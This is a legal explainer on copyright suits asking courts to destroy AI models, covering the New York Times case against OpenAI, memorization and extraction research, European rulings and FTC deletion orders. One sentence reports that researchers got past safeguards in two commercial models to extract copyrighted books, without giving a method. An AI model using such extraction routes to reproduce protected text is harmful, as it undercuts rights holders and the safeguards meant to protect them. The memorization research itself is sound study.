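# Copyright Suits That Ask Courts to Destroy AI Models

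## What have copyright owners asked for, and what does the statute say?

On 27 December 2023 The New York Times Company sued Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement in federal court in Manhattan. In its *Complaint* (2023), the company asked for damages, costs, and court orders to stop the alleged infringement and to destroy "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works". An LLM, or large language model, is an AI system that writes text in response to text, and GPT is OpenAI's family of LLMs. "Times Works" are the newspaper's registered articles and other pieces, which it then said numbered more than three million. The legal basis for the destruction request is section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, a 1976 provision whose examples include printing plates and film negatives. If a judge granted the request in full, OpenAI and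 Microsoft would have to delete the models and could not pay to keep using them.

### From training set to model

The request covers both the model and its training set. A training set is a stored collection of texts or images, and making one involves literally copying them. OpenAI built an early set, WebText, from the pages behind 45 million links on Reddit. The Seattle Times' *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Microsoft puts the newspaper's website 221st among WebText's sources. Training sets also often draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's very large scrape of the web. A consultant for a group of local newspapers searched one filtered snapshot of Common Crawl and found more than 115 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from their sites, according to Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026).

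A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with no useful values. Training software feeds it stretches of text, and the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights encode enough of the patterns of language for the model to write new text.

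A company runs a model's weights to answer a customer's question and no longer needs the training set to do so. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson (2024), in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, points out that the model and the training set may belong to different organisations. LAION, a German nonprofit, prepared the data set (a list of links to images) that Stability AI used to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. A model therefore still works after its training set is deleted, and if only the model is deleted, the training set can be used to train another. But models can also memorize particular passages well enough to reproduce them.

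Infringement means doing, without permission, something that the Copyright Act reserves to the copyright owner, such as reproducing a work or distributing copies of it to the public. Fair use is the main defence. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the defendant took;
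- the effect on the work's market or value.

Courts judge fair use one use at a time, as the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) stresses, so the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another. This matters for remedies because section 503(b) covers only copies that violate the owner's rights and the means of reproducing them, so a judge does not reach the question of destroying a copy that fair use protects.

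### Section 503

Section 503 (*Remedies for infringement*, U.S. Code, 2024) has two operative parts. Under subsection (a), a court may impound things, or have them seized and held, at any time while the suit is pending. The court can impound copies that the plaintiff only claims are infringing, and according to the House of Representatives report on the 1976 Act, it can do so as soon as the plaintiff sues. Since 2008, courts have also been able to impound business records of how the copies were made and sold. The Times did not list impoundment among the remedies it wanted.

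Destruction comes under subsection (b), and only as part of a final judgment. By then the court must have found infringement. Two classes of things are open to it:

- copies "made or used in violation" of the owner's exclusive rights;
- plates, molds, masters, film negatives and "other articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced" (a phonorecord is an object, such as a disc, that holds recorded sound).

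The statute allows a court to order the destruction of copies that somebody made or used unlawfully, and of plates or molds that can be used to reproduce such copies. Its wording does not require the plate or mold itself to be an infringing copy.

According to the House report, Congress wrote "made or used" so that courts could also deal with copies that someone made and acquired lawfully but then used to infringe, such as by renting or performing them without a license. It wrote "destruction or other reasonable disposition" to loosen the previous statute, under which courts could order infringing articles delivered up for destruction. A judge can now have the articles sold, given to the plaintiff, or dealt with in another way that prevents "needless waste" and is fairer. It is a little hard to picture what the milder options would mean for a language model. Giving the weights to the Times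 would fit the statute's wording, but those weights also derive from the writing of many other people.

Both subsections use the word "may", so a plaintiff who proves infringement has no right to have anything destroyed. Samuelson compares the judge's discretion here to the discretion to refuse an injunction.

The Times separately asks for a permanent injunction, a court order telling a person or company to stop doing something or, less often, to do something. An injunction could forbid OpenAI to run a certain model but let it keep the weights, which it could use again if it later bought a licence or the court lifted the order. Destruction would eliminate the weights themselves. The two remedies can overlap, since a plaintiff may ask for destruction as one term of an injunction.

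### Three acts of copying

The New York Times alleges direct infringement at three points in a model's life cycle, and these allegations do not all support destroying the same thing. The Times sets them out most clearly, and in order, in the first count of the amended complaint it proposed in June 2026 (The New York Times, 2026).

One possible infringement is the building of the training sets. On this account, OpenAI scraped articles from the newspaper's websites, took more from data sets that others had compiled, and stored and processed them all on a supercomputing platform that Microsoft provided. If that was infringement, the training sets consist of unlawful copies and clearly fall within section 503(b). The section would not automatically cover the models too. To have them destroyed on this basis, the Times would have to argue that a model is forfeit because of how its developer made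 it, which Samuelson likens to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" (a doctrine that excludes evidence the police obtained through an illegal search). As of early 2024, she wrote, courts had been unwilling to adopt such a theory in copyright.

The Times also alleges that storing and reproducing the models themselves is infringement, because the GPT models have memorized its articles and anyone who copies a model copies the articles with it. In its original complaint, the Times wrote that the models "embody unauthorized copies". This allegation supports destruction most directly, because if it is true, the weights are an infringing copy, like a pirated book. The Times makes it "on information and belief", which means that it believes the allegation but does not claim to know it first-hand. Whether weights can be a copy at all is also in dispute.

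The remaining act is the production of outputs. When ChatGPT prints a Times article for a user, the text on the screen may be an infringing copy, and the model is then arguably an article by means of which more such copies may be reproduced, like a plate or mold. But the source of the text matters, because some products look up web pages when a user asks a question and pass them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) of the Daily News newspapers, which are suing over the same conduct, describes Microsoft's Copilot returning the full text of a Chicago Tribune article one day after it went online, too soon for any model to have had it in its training data. This is good evidence against the search feature, but it does little to support deleting the weights, since a model that had never seen a Tribune article in training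 could have done the same.

The two sides measure very differently how often memorized text reaches ordinary users. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in every 830,000. That is the defendant's own count, and it measures what users happened to receive. The statutory test for plates and molds is capacity ("may be reproduced"), so a low rate does not take a model outside section 503(b), though it would surely influence a judge deciding whether to use the power. Richner Communications and its co-plaintiffs also say they believe OpenAI has withdrawn from public use the model versions that gave the near-verbatim answers in earlier complaints. If so, the models with the most evidence against them may not be the ones that matter commercially.

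The allegations that concern the model weights depend on memorization. Without memorization, the Times has a case for destroying the training sets and perhaps for changing how the search feature works. To have the models destroyed, it would again have to argue that they are tainted because they were made from infringing copies.

### Who else has asked

In February 2024 Samuelson reviewed the 16 copyright complaints against developers of generative AI and found that four explicitly asked for the destruction of models. She named the Times and Thomson Reuters, which was suing the legal research company Ross Intelligence, and also discussed what would happen if Getty Images won such an order against Stability AI. In her view, the Times went farthest. It included "other LLM models" in its request without specifying whose, although Microsoft and the OpenAI companies are the only defendants.

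The count is nearly three years old, so the proportion may have changed a good deal. Samuelson expected some plaintiffs to add the request later or include it in a request for an injunction. A count of explicit demands would miss the second group.

The allegation that models contain copies of plaintiffs' work has clearly spread. In June 2026 Richner Communications and other local publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that retrievable copies of their articles "remain encoded within the models' parameters" (their weights). The Seattle Times and Newsday made a similar allegation on 4 September, that the models "retain infringing copies". A plaintiff needs an allegation like this to ask for a model's destruction, but it is equally useful in a suit for money alone, so it is not a sign that these publishers want the models destroyed.

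When The New York Times drafted its request, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4 Turbo. The Seattle Times, in its later complaint, lists OpenAI's models from GPT-1, released in 2018, to GPT-6 Astra. Read literally, The New York Times's phrase "all GPT or other LLM models" would cover every later model that also incorporates its articles.

### The Times case since 2023

The suit is now part of a multidistrict litigation, which puts similar federal cases before one judge for pretrial proceedings. Judge Sidney Stein has the newspapers' and book authors' cases against OpenAI in New York. Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025) reported that in spring 2025 Stein let the main infringement claims go ahead and dismissed some others.

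On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* that a company which provides a service is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended the service to be used for infringement. The Times responded to the decision in *The Times’s Response to OpenAI’s Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), saying it would drop its claim over infringement by ChatGPT's users, drop a trademark claim, and rewrite its claim that Microsoft had contributed to OpenAI's infringement. The accompanying proposed complaint kept the destruction request word for word.

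On 6 August Judge Stein dismissed for good the user-infringement and trademark claims that the Times had proposed to drop, refused to let it add new theories against Microsoft, and gave it fifteen days to file a complaint that matched the ruling, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on a blog that follows AI litigation. The Times filed on 21 August. The dispute was about secondary liability and trademarks, not the direct infringement claims on which the destruction request rests, so that request has presumably carried over.

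On 1 September the US Department of Justice filed in support of OpenAI. It argued that training copies text to learn statistical patterns, a purpose quite unlike that of journalism, and that training alone shows nothing to the public and so cannot substitute for a newspaper. It said outputs raise separate questions that courts should decide case by case. It also warned that compulsory licensing would favour the largest US technology companies and foreign competitors. Matthew Sag, a law professor who has argued for a similar view of training since 2009, called the filing a huge victory for OpenAI in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), but noted that the judge "is still free to ignore it".

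In a footnote to its filing, the Department of Justice wrote that any forward-looking remedy must go no further than giving the plaintiffs complete relief, and that "a tiny sliver of anomalous reconstructive outputs" could not justify one that cuts off a model's outputs in general, let alone training. The footnote does not mention destruction. It cites *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about how far injunctions may extend, and the power to order destruction, which Congress wrote into the Copyright Act, arguably has different limits. Still, this would be an obvious argument for OpenAI to make if the case reaches remedies.

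Three days later OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations all moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on issues where the important facts are not genuinely disputed. The publishers say the defendants took 10.8 million articles. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they have since asked Stein not to rule that the copying was fair use. OpenAI has published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes one that OpenAI left out, from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia supports neither side. It thinks training the models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Such a ruling would give the publishers a win on outputs but very little help in getting the weights destroyed.

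In March, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) reported that the last briefs were due on 6 November. No hearing date had been set at that point. The chronology in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* listed no decision on the motions as of 25 November. Even a complete win for the Times on liability would not immediately lead to a deletion order, because section 503(b) requires a final judgment and Stein would still have to decide on remedies.

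## Do model weights count as something a court can destroy?

Under Section 503(b), The New York Times can make two arguments for destroying the weights of OpenAI's models. It can argue that a model is itself an infringing copy of the newspaper's stories, or that the model is one of the "other articles" that can be used to reproduce such copies. Scholars and courts have paid far more attention to the first argument, which depends on what the weights retain from training.

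### Memorization and extraction

A trained model outputs only the probabilities of the next token. Separate software, called the decoding procedure, selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Some procedures select tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Others search for the most probable continuation and normally produce the same answer to the same prompt.

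*The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), by Yale computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann, defines memorization for lawyers. A model has memorized a piece of training data if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), by Stanford law professor Mark Lemley and Cooper, gives an example from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024. After the words "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley", the model puts almost all of the probability on the way the first Harry Potter book continues, although many other continuations are possible in ordinary English.

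Extraction means deliberately getting a model to output text from its training data. Success is evidence that the model memorized the text during training. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it didn't, because another prompt or a better method might have worked.

Researchers can measure how strongly a model has memorized a passage. They give it 50 tokens from a book and calculate the probability that it will produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of the individual token probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀, so it shrinks quickly unless each one is close to 100%. For a 95% chance of reproducing the passage exactly, the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be about 99.9%. Even a 0.1% chance requires a mean of about 87%.

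For comparison, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested books that the model could not have seen, such as sequels published after its training, and got probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A passage that appears once in 1,000 tries is at least ten trillion times more likely than a passage from one of these books, so coincidence is not a serious explanation for it.

### When is a memorized text a copy?

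The Copyright Act defines a copy as a physical object in which a work is fixed. The work can be fixed by a method invented after Congress passed the Act, and people may need a machine to read or reproduce it. It must be stable enough to last more than a moment. Weights are stable enough, since they can sit on a disk for years, but it is hard to say whether they already contain an article or whether the model makes it afresh each time somebody asks.

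Lemley and Cooper expect courts to apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. They call this conclusion tentative and do not much like it as policy. Lemley has represented AI developers in several copyright suits, though he had no clients when the article came out.

*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* easily passes the test. Throughout the book, Llama 3.1 70B has a better than 95% chance of continuing a 50-token passage word for word. Given a short snippet from the opening and a deterministic decoding procedure, the model generated all 304 pages with a 99.2% match to the original, and most of the differences were formatting or American spellings. It also generated hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from that book's first sentence. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find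 a copy here, or at least "near-perfect blueprints" for one.

Meta trained its Llama models on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, but thousands of attempts to extract the text failed. Given the opening sentences, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a different story in a similar voice. It named the main character, whom the prompt had not mentioned, so training on the book had left some trace. But copyright protects the author's expression, and the model had not retained enough of Kadrey's for anyone to retrieve.

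A text that comes out once in 1,000 tries is harder to classify. Someone who ran the prompt 1,000 times would have only about a 63% chance of seeing it. Lemley and Cooper picture the model as an enormous tree of possible continuations. Nobody would say that the 999 other answers were already in the weights, so it seems odd to say that the infringing one was. They conclude that the model probably holds ingredients for the text and not a copy of it.

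Lemley and Cooper also give a reason to doubt this. A passage with a 0.1% chance of being generated may still be by far the most likely continuation, if every alternative has a chance of, say, one in 100 million. A decoding procedure that searches for the most probable sequence will then find the passage with a single prompt, which they report happens in many cases. A rate of once in 1,000 tries is therefore not enough to show that the model contains no copy, and their "no copy" verdict applies only to texts that such searches don't find.

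It is a little strange for a file's legal status to depend on how well researchers can extract text from it. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B have not changed since 2024, but a better extraction method could make them count as a copy of another thousand books. Lemley and Cooper accept this consequence. Proof by extraction also takes a lot of computing. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of GPU time to test Llama models on about 0.1% of the books in one collection of roughly 200,000.

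A newspaper would not have to test everything, though, because copying part of one work can infringe. Nobody can yet identify which weights hold a given article, so if a court found that a model contained one Times article, the infringing copy would in practice be the whole file. The judge would have discretion to decide whether one article could justify destroying it.

### Evidence from commercial models

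Anyone can download Llama 3.1 70B and run it with a decoding procedure of their choice. OpenAI sells access to its models through products whose filters may block a passage the model has memorized. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported that they had nevertheless extracted large portions of books, nearly word for word, from the commercial systems GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. According to Lemley and Cooper, the researchers had to get past safeguards in the first two but not in the others.

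This is closer to the Times's situation, although it concerns books and all four models date from 2025. The newspaper has its own evidence from GPT-4. In one example that Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce, the model wrote several paragraphs of an investigation into New York's taxi industry with only scattered changes. The Times's prompts ranged from a sentence to several paragraphs of the original article.

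Estimates of how much of their training data models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and the method, so there is no reliable general figure. Llama 3.1 70B memorized the Harry Potter book much more heavily than Meta's earlier models of about the same size, so evidence about one GPT model would not automatically apply to the next.

### The dispute over what the weights contain

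Cooper and Grimmelmann's standard is easier to meet than the later test. They argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law, and they require only that the probability of getting the text be too high for coincidence. A passage that appears once in 1,000 tries easily meets that standard. Cooper also co-wrote the later article, which accepts that such a passage is memorized but doubts that the law would call it a copy.

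The US Copyright Office took a similarly broad view in its 2025 report on AI training. As Lemley and Cooper summarize it, the Office reasoned that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is fixed too. They note that the Office cited no case for this reasoning. The Office also assumed that the weights contain the text, which is the point in dispute.

If a model's weights count as a copy of a copyrighted text, the consequences extend well beyond OpenAI. Making the model or copying its weights would infringe copyright, subject to defences such as fair use, even if nobody ever prompted the model to produce the text. Developers who publish their weights would therefore face more legal risk than those who keep them private, a difference Lemley and Cooper find hard to justify.

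OpenAI has blamed the prompts. In January 2024 it wrote that the Times had either told the model to regurgitate articles or picked its examples from many attempts, and that this was "not typical or allowed user activity". The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's argument by comparing the model to a toothpick. In his comparison, you can find any Times article in a toothpick if you measure its length precisely enough and translate the digits into English. On this view, the user does the copying with a neutral tool.

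Adi Haviv and colleagues made a more technical case in February 2026. They argue that nobody can read a text directly off the weights, and that extracting one relies on prompts and prior knowledge of what to look for. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which has information about the picture but needs another system to turn it into an image. They also think that much of what models memorize is generic or only weakly protected. Oren Bracha, a law professor, likewise argues that copyright should not reach what happens inside a model, where the text communicates nothing to anyone.

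Lemley and Cooper reply that there is no second system in an extraction experiment, because the model itself generates the text. They and others have also extracted a lot of creative writing. They sympathize with Bracha on policy and would prefer a rule based only on outputs, but they doubt that this is current US law. Courts protect unpublished letters, for instance, even though hardly anyone reads them.

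The best test of these analogies is probably how much of the text the user has to supply. Microsoft Word can produce any novel, but only if someone types it. Cowen's toothpick works the same way, since the instructions for measuring it would have to be as long and exact as the article. With the Harry Potter book, one snippet was enough to produce 304 pages, so the rest of the text must have come from the model. Getting several paragraphs of an article from a prompt of several paragraphs is less impressive, but the model still had to supply the continuation.

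### What courts have decided

Some early plaintiffs tried to avoid the question of memorization by claiming that a model is a derivative work (an adaptation, like a translation or a film version) of everything in its training set. If that were right, a publisher could call a model infringing without extracting any text from it. In 2023, federal judges in California dismissed such claims in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which concerned images, and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which concerned books. The judge in *Kadrey* called the theory "nonsensical". A derivative work has to be substantially similar to the protected expression in the original, and a file of weights as a whole does not resemble a novel.

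These rulings concern what follows from training alone. They do not settle whether a model that can reproduce a particular work contains a copy of it. No US court had addressed that question when Lemley and Cooper wrote in July 2026, but two European courts had done so in November 2025 and reached opposite conclusions.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a given song's lyrics were, with web search switched off in the customised versions they used. The chatbot gave recognizable versions of the lyrics. OpenAI said the questions had provoked the answers, and tried to show this by getting four lines from two of the songs with 13 riddles whose answers were the words of those lines. The judges at Munich's regional court thought this rather supported GEMA. Their judgment, LG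 München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), found GEMA's questions nothing like the riddles and ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex.

The Munich court held that memorizing the lyrics in the model was a reproduction, even though the lyrics were spread across the parameters and nobody could isolate them there. EU law helped GEMA because it defines reproduction broadly, as direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, "by any means and in any form". The American definition of a copy is worded differently, so the Times could use the court's reasoning about evidence more easily than its legal conclusion.

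LG München I ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the chatbot's answers and in its models, as it had done in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI also had to disclose its use of the lyrics and the resulting revenue, and it owes damages. The order does not require OpenAI to delete a model, but an output filter would address only the chatbot's answers, since the lyrics would still be in the weights. Conventus Law, a legal news service, mentions filters, licences and retraining future versions as ways to comply. A licence would be the simplest option for a model that already exists.

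The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The case could then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Both sides had suggested asking that court for guidance at the outset, but the Munich judges declined, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU court has since suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. That opinion concerns outputs, so it may not help much with the weights.

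The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026 (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). It again treated memorization as reproduction, this time comparing the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still counts as a copy. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that Suno may no longer offer the songs and must reveal its revenues, with damages to follow. In early September Suno still had time to appeal.

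In Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The judgment quotes evidence that the model's weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images. Stability's former chief executive described the model as two billion images squeezed into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, so the model could not hold them all. It could still hold a few, because models memorize some images more than others, and researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion.

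Lemley and Cooper point out that the English court had a different kind of model and different evidence before it. The two decisions may therefore conflict less than they seem. The English court might have ruled differently if it had seen simple prompts produce Getty's photographs, and the court hearing GEMA's claim might have dismissed it if it had seen no extracted lyrics. Getty has appealed and would ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, a preview of the 2026 hearing by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

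### The model as a copying device

Even if the Times loses the argument that the weights are copies, it could still rely on section 503(b)'s "other articles", which need not be infringing copies themselves. This matters most for texts that are hard to extract. A printing plate that produced a legible page once in 1,000 impressions would still be a plate, even if Lemley and Cooper are right that a model with the same success rate contains only ingredients. A filter in ChatGPT would not obviously take the weights out of the section, because the weights could still generate the text without it.

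Read literally, the section covers too much. People can reproduce a Times article with a photocopier, a laptop or Microsoft Word, and Congress is unlikely to have meant to put every office computer at risk of destruction. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. The listed plates, molds and film negatives each carry a particular work, whereas a photocopier copies whatever the user puts on the glass.

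If "other articles" must also carry a particular work, the term would not cover ordinary computers or a model that has memorized nothing. A model that has memorized a good deal is more like a printing plate. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model is not like a VCR, because it is better at generating some outputs than others. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, is very good at reproducing one Harry Potter book and apparently useless for reproducing *Sandman Slim*. On this reading, the second route still requires memorization, but perhaps a weaker form than the first.

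On Cooper and Grimmelmann's account, a model can be both a copy and an article for making copies, because the memorized text is in the model before anyone uses it to generate an output. A film negative is also both, since it holds the film and a laboratory makes prints from it. One objection is that Section 503 lists copies and the articles for making them separately, which might suggest that Congress thought of them as different things. A model would then be a tool for making copies and not a copy itself. But this objection would do more to limit OpenAI's liability for making the model than to protect the weights from destruction, because the section covers both classes.

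### Infringing training, lawful weights

A publisher can prove that training infringed its copyright and still fail to get the model destroyed. Suppose a court held that OpenAI infringed by copying articles into its training sets. If an article's text could not be retrieved from the model, as with *Sandman Slim*, the weights would be neither a copy of the article nor a good device for making one. The publisher would then have only the "fruit of the poisonous tree" theory. This may happen often if Samuelson was right in 2024 that models do not generally contain recognizable expression from their training data, though most of the extraction results described above are more recent.

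The distinction became more important in September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence's copying of Thomson Reuters's material to build training data was not fair use (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and their decision does not bind the court in New York. Even if Judge Stein followed it, the Times would have shown only that the training set infringes, and would still have to prove that the weights qualify for destruction.

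OpenAI could also concede that a model contains a copy and argue that the copy is too trivial to matter. Courts have excused copying on this ground when, for example, a work appears so briefly in the background of a film that viewers would not notice it. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a text that users cannot practically extract from ChatGPT might qualify. This would extend the existing doctrine, and they cite a study that found defendants who argue triviality usually lose.

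Fair use is the more serious defence. If a model never outputs a memorized article and the article only influences how it writes other things, Lemley and Cooper think the case for fair use is much the same as for training. One difference is that developers sell access to the model but not to the training set, and the Supreme Court gave commercial use more weight in 2023. They wrote that US courts had so far held that training models is fair use, but the Third Circuit's ruling has since complicated that. The issue is still open in New York. In November, Cooke (2026) reported in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers* that the music industry had filed its own brief on fair use in the newspapers' and authors' case.

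If a simple prompt gets a whole article out of a model, a court is more likely to find a copy in the weights. The defence is also weaker in that case, because readers have less reason to pay the newspaper for the article.

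## Has anyone been made to delete a model?

Several US companies have had to delete AI models under consumer protection and privacy law, not copyright law. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ordered the destruction of a generative model under section 503. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) found that no court had yet ruled on model deletion under any body of law. *Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026) notes that the US Supreme Court has not considered remedies that erase algorithms either.

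### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, first ordered a company to delete its algorithms in 2019. The company, Cambridge Analytica, was a political consultancy that had collected personal information from Facebook users after telling them it would take nothing that identified them. It trained algorithms on this data to target political and commercial advertisements. The FTC made the fairly standard demand that it delete the data, and also ordered it to delete anything it had built from the data.

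Wilf-Townsend traces similar wording through the orders that followed:

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deceiving Facebook users about the data it collected | Any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misleading users about face recognition and the deletion of their photos | Models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" the users' data |
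| WW International, for its Kurbo app (2022) | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app | Models or algorithms, in nearly the same words |
| Ring (2023) | Its treatment of customers' video recordings | Models developed from reviewing and annotating the recordings, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible" |
| Rite Aid (2024) | A face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals | Models or algorithms derived "in whole or in part" from customers' photos and videos |

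Such an FTC order covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with data that was unlawfully obtained or used, even if the model has memorized none of it. The FTC therefore does not have to determine what the weights contain. This approach resembles the "fruit of the poisonous tree" theory. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, defended it by arguing that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it.

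Everalbum is the clearest example of a company obeying such an order. It ran a photo storage app and had trained face recognition software on its users' pictures. The settlement gave it ninety days to delete the affected models. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a deletion order can work in practice, at least for a specialised model that its developer can presumably afford to replace.

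The exception in the Ring order is harder to interpret. Weights are files, which are easy to delete, but a company might still say that deletion is infeasible if it had built later products on a model or merged it with others. OpenAI could perhaps make a similar argument about a GPT model whose outputs it had used to train newer ones, although section 503(b) has no such exception.

None of these companies fought the remedy in court. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and put up no defence, and the others settled. Federal judges signed the Kurbo, Ring and Rite Aid orders only after the two sides had agreed on the terms. The FTC relied on its general powers to order relief, since Congress has passed no law about deleting models. The orders are good evidence that a regulator can get a company to delete a model, but we can infer little from them about what a judge would do if a developer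 objected. Wilf-Townsend thinks the orders' wording could be grossly disproportionate for a model trained on a vast data set, but accepts that it was plausibly reasonable in the cases where the FTC has used it.

The FTC has not always asked for models to be deleted. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping recordings of children's voices from its Alexa devices, using them to train speech recognition, and deceiving parents about whether it had deleted them. Amazon had to stop using recordings to create or improve models once the law required their deletion, but it could keep the models it had already trained on them. The FTC had treated Ring, which Amazon also owns, quite differently in an order about a month earlier. Some commentators list the Alexa case as an example of model deletion, but Wilf-Townsend does not, because the order limits only future training.

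In the Times case, an order like the one in the Alexa case would bar OpenAI from training on the newspaper's articles again but let it keep every existing GPT model running. That injunction would be much milder than the one the Times has requested.

In January 2025 the FTC issued orders with similar deletion wording against two location-data companies, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. The agency has become less keen on such measures under the Trump administration. On 22 December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing company, partly because of the burden on AI innovation (Krawiec, *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). That order concerned AI-written reviews and did not require deleting a model, but in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures".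 In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) took this as a sign that the FTC might abandon such deletions.

At least one AI company, Clarifai, has deleted models, but it is not clear whether it had to or chose to. Clarifai received about three million users' photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014, without the users' knowledge. After the FTC settled with OkCupid, Clarifai certified on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the face recognition models trained on them, according to Tech and Business' *Clarifai deletes 3M OkCupid photos after FTC privacy settlement*.

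### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters's suit against Ross Intelligence has come closer than any other copyright case to a decision on destruction. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross built a competing search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million opinions, which nobody owns copyright in. The search engine did not generate text or show users any headnotes.

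The copying happened during training. A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". To save effort, the writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Ross then converted the memos into a form its software could learn from. On 11 February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that the copying was not fair use. The ABA Journal reported that he had changed his earlier view of the case.

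Thomson Reuters had asked for an order against offering the search engine at all, and for the "removal and destruction of Westlaw Content" from it. Samuelson counted this among the requests to destroy models, but the wording in Thomson Reuters's 2020 complaint is narrower. It would clearly cover stored headnotes, but much less clearly the trained software, which had learned from the headnotes which passages answer which questions but did not have to reproduce them. Thomson Reuters would probably need the "poisonous tree" theory to have the software destroyed.

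No judge has decided the matter. Judge Bibas let Ross appeal early on only two questions: whether the Westlaw material was original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair. The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on both on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. The opinion does not address remedies because they were not part of the appeal.

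Ross then asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that the judges refused on 2 December and that Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court. That court takes few of the cases brought to it. If it took this one, it would most likely consider fair use and leave remedies to Bibas.

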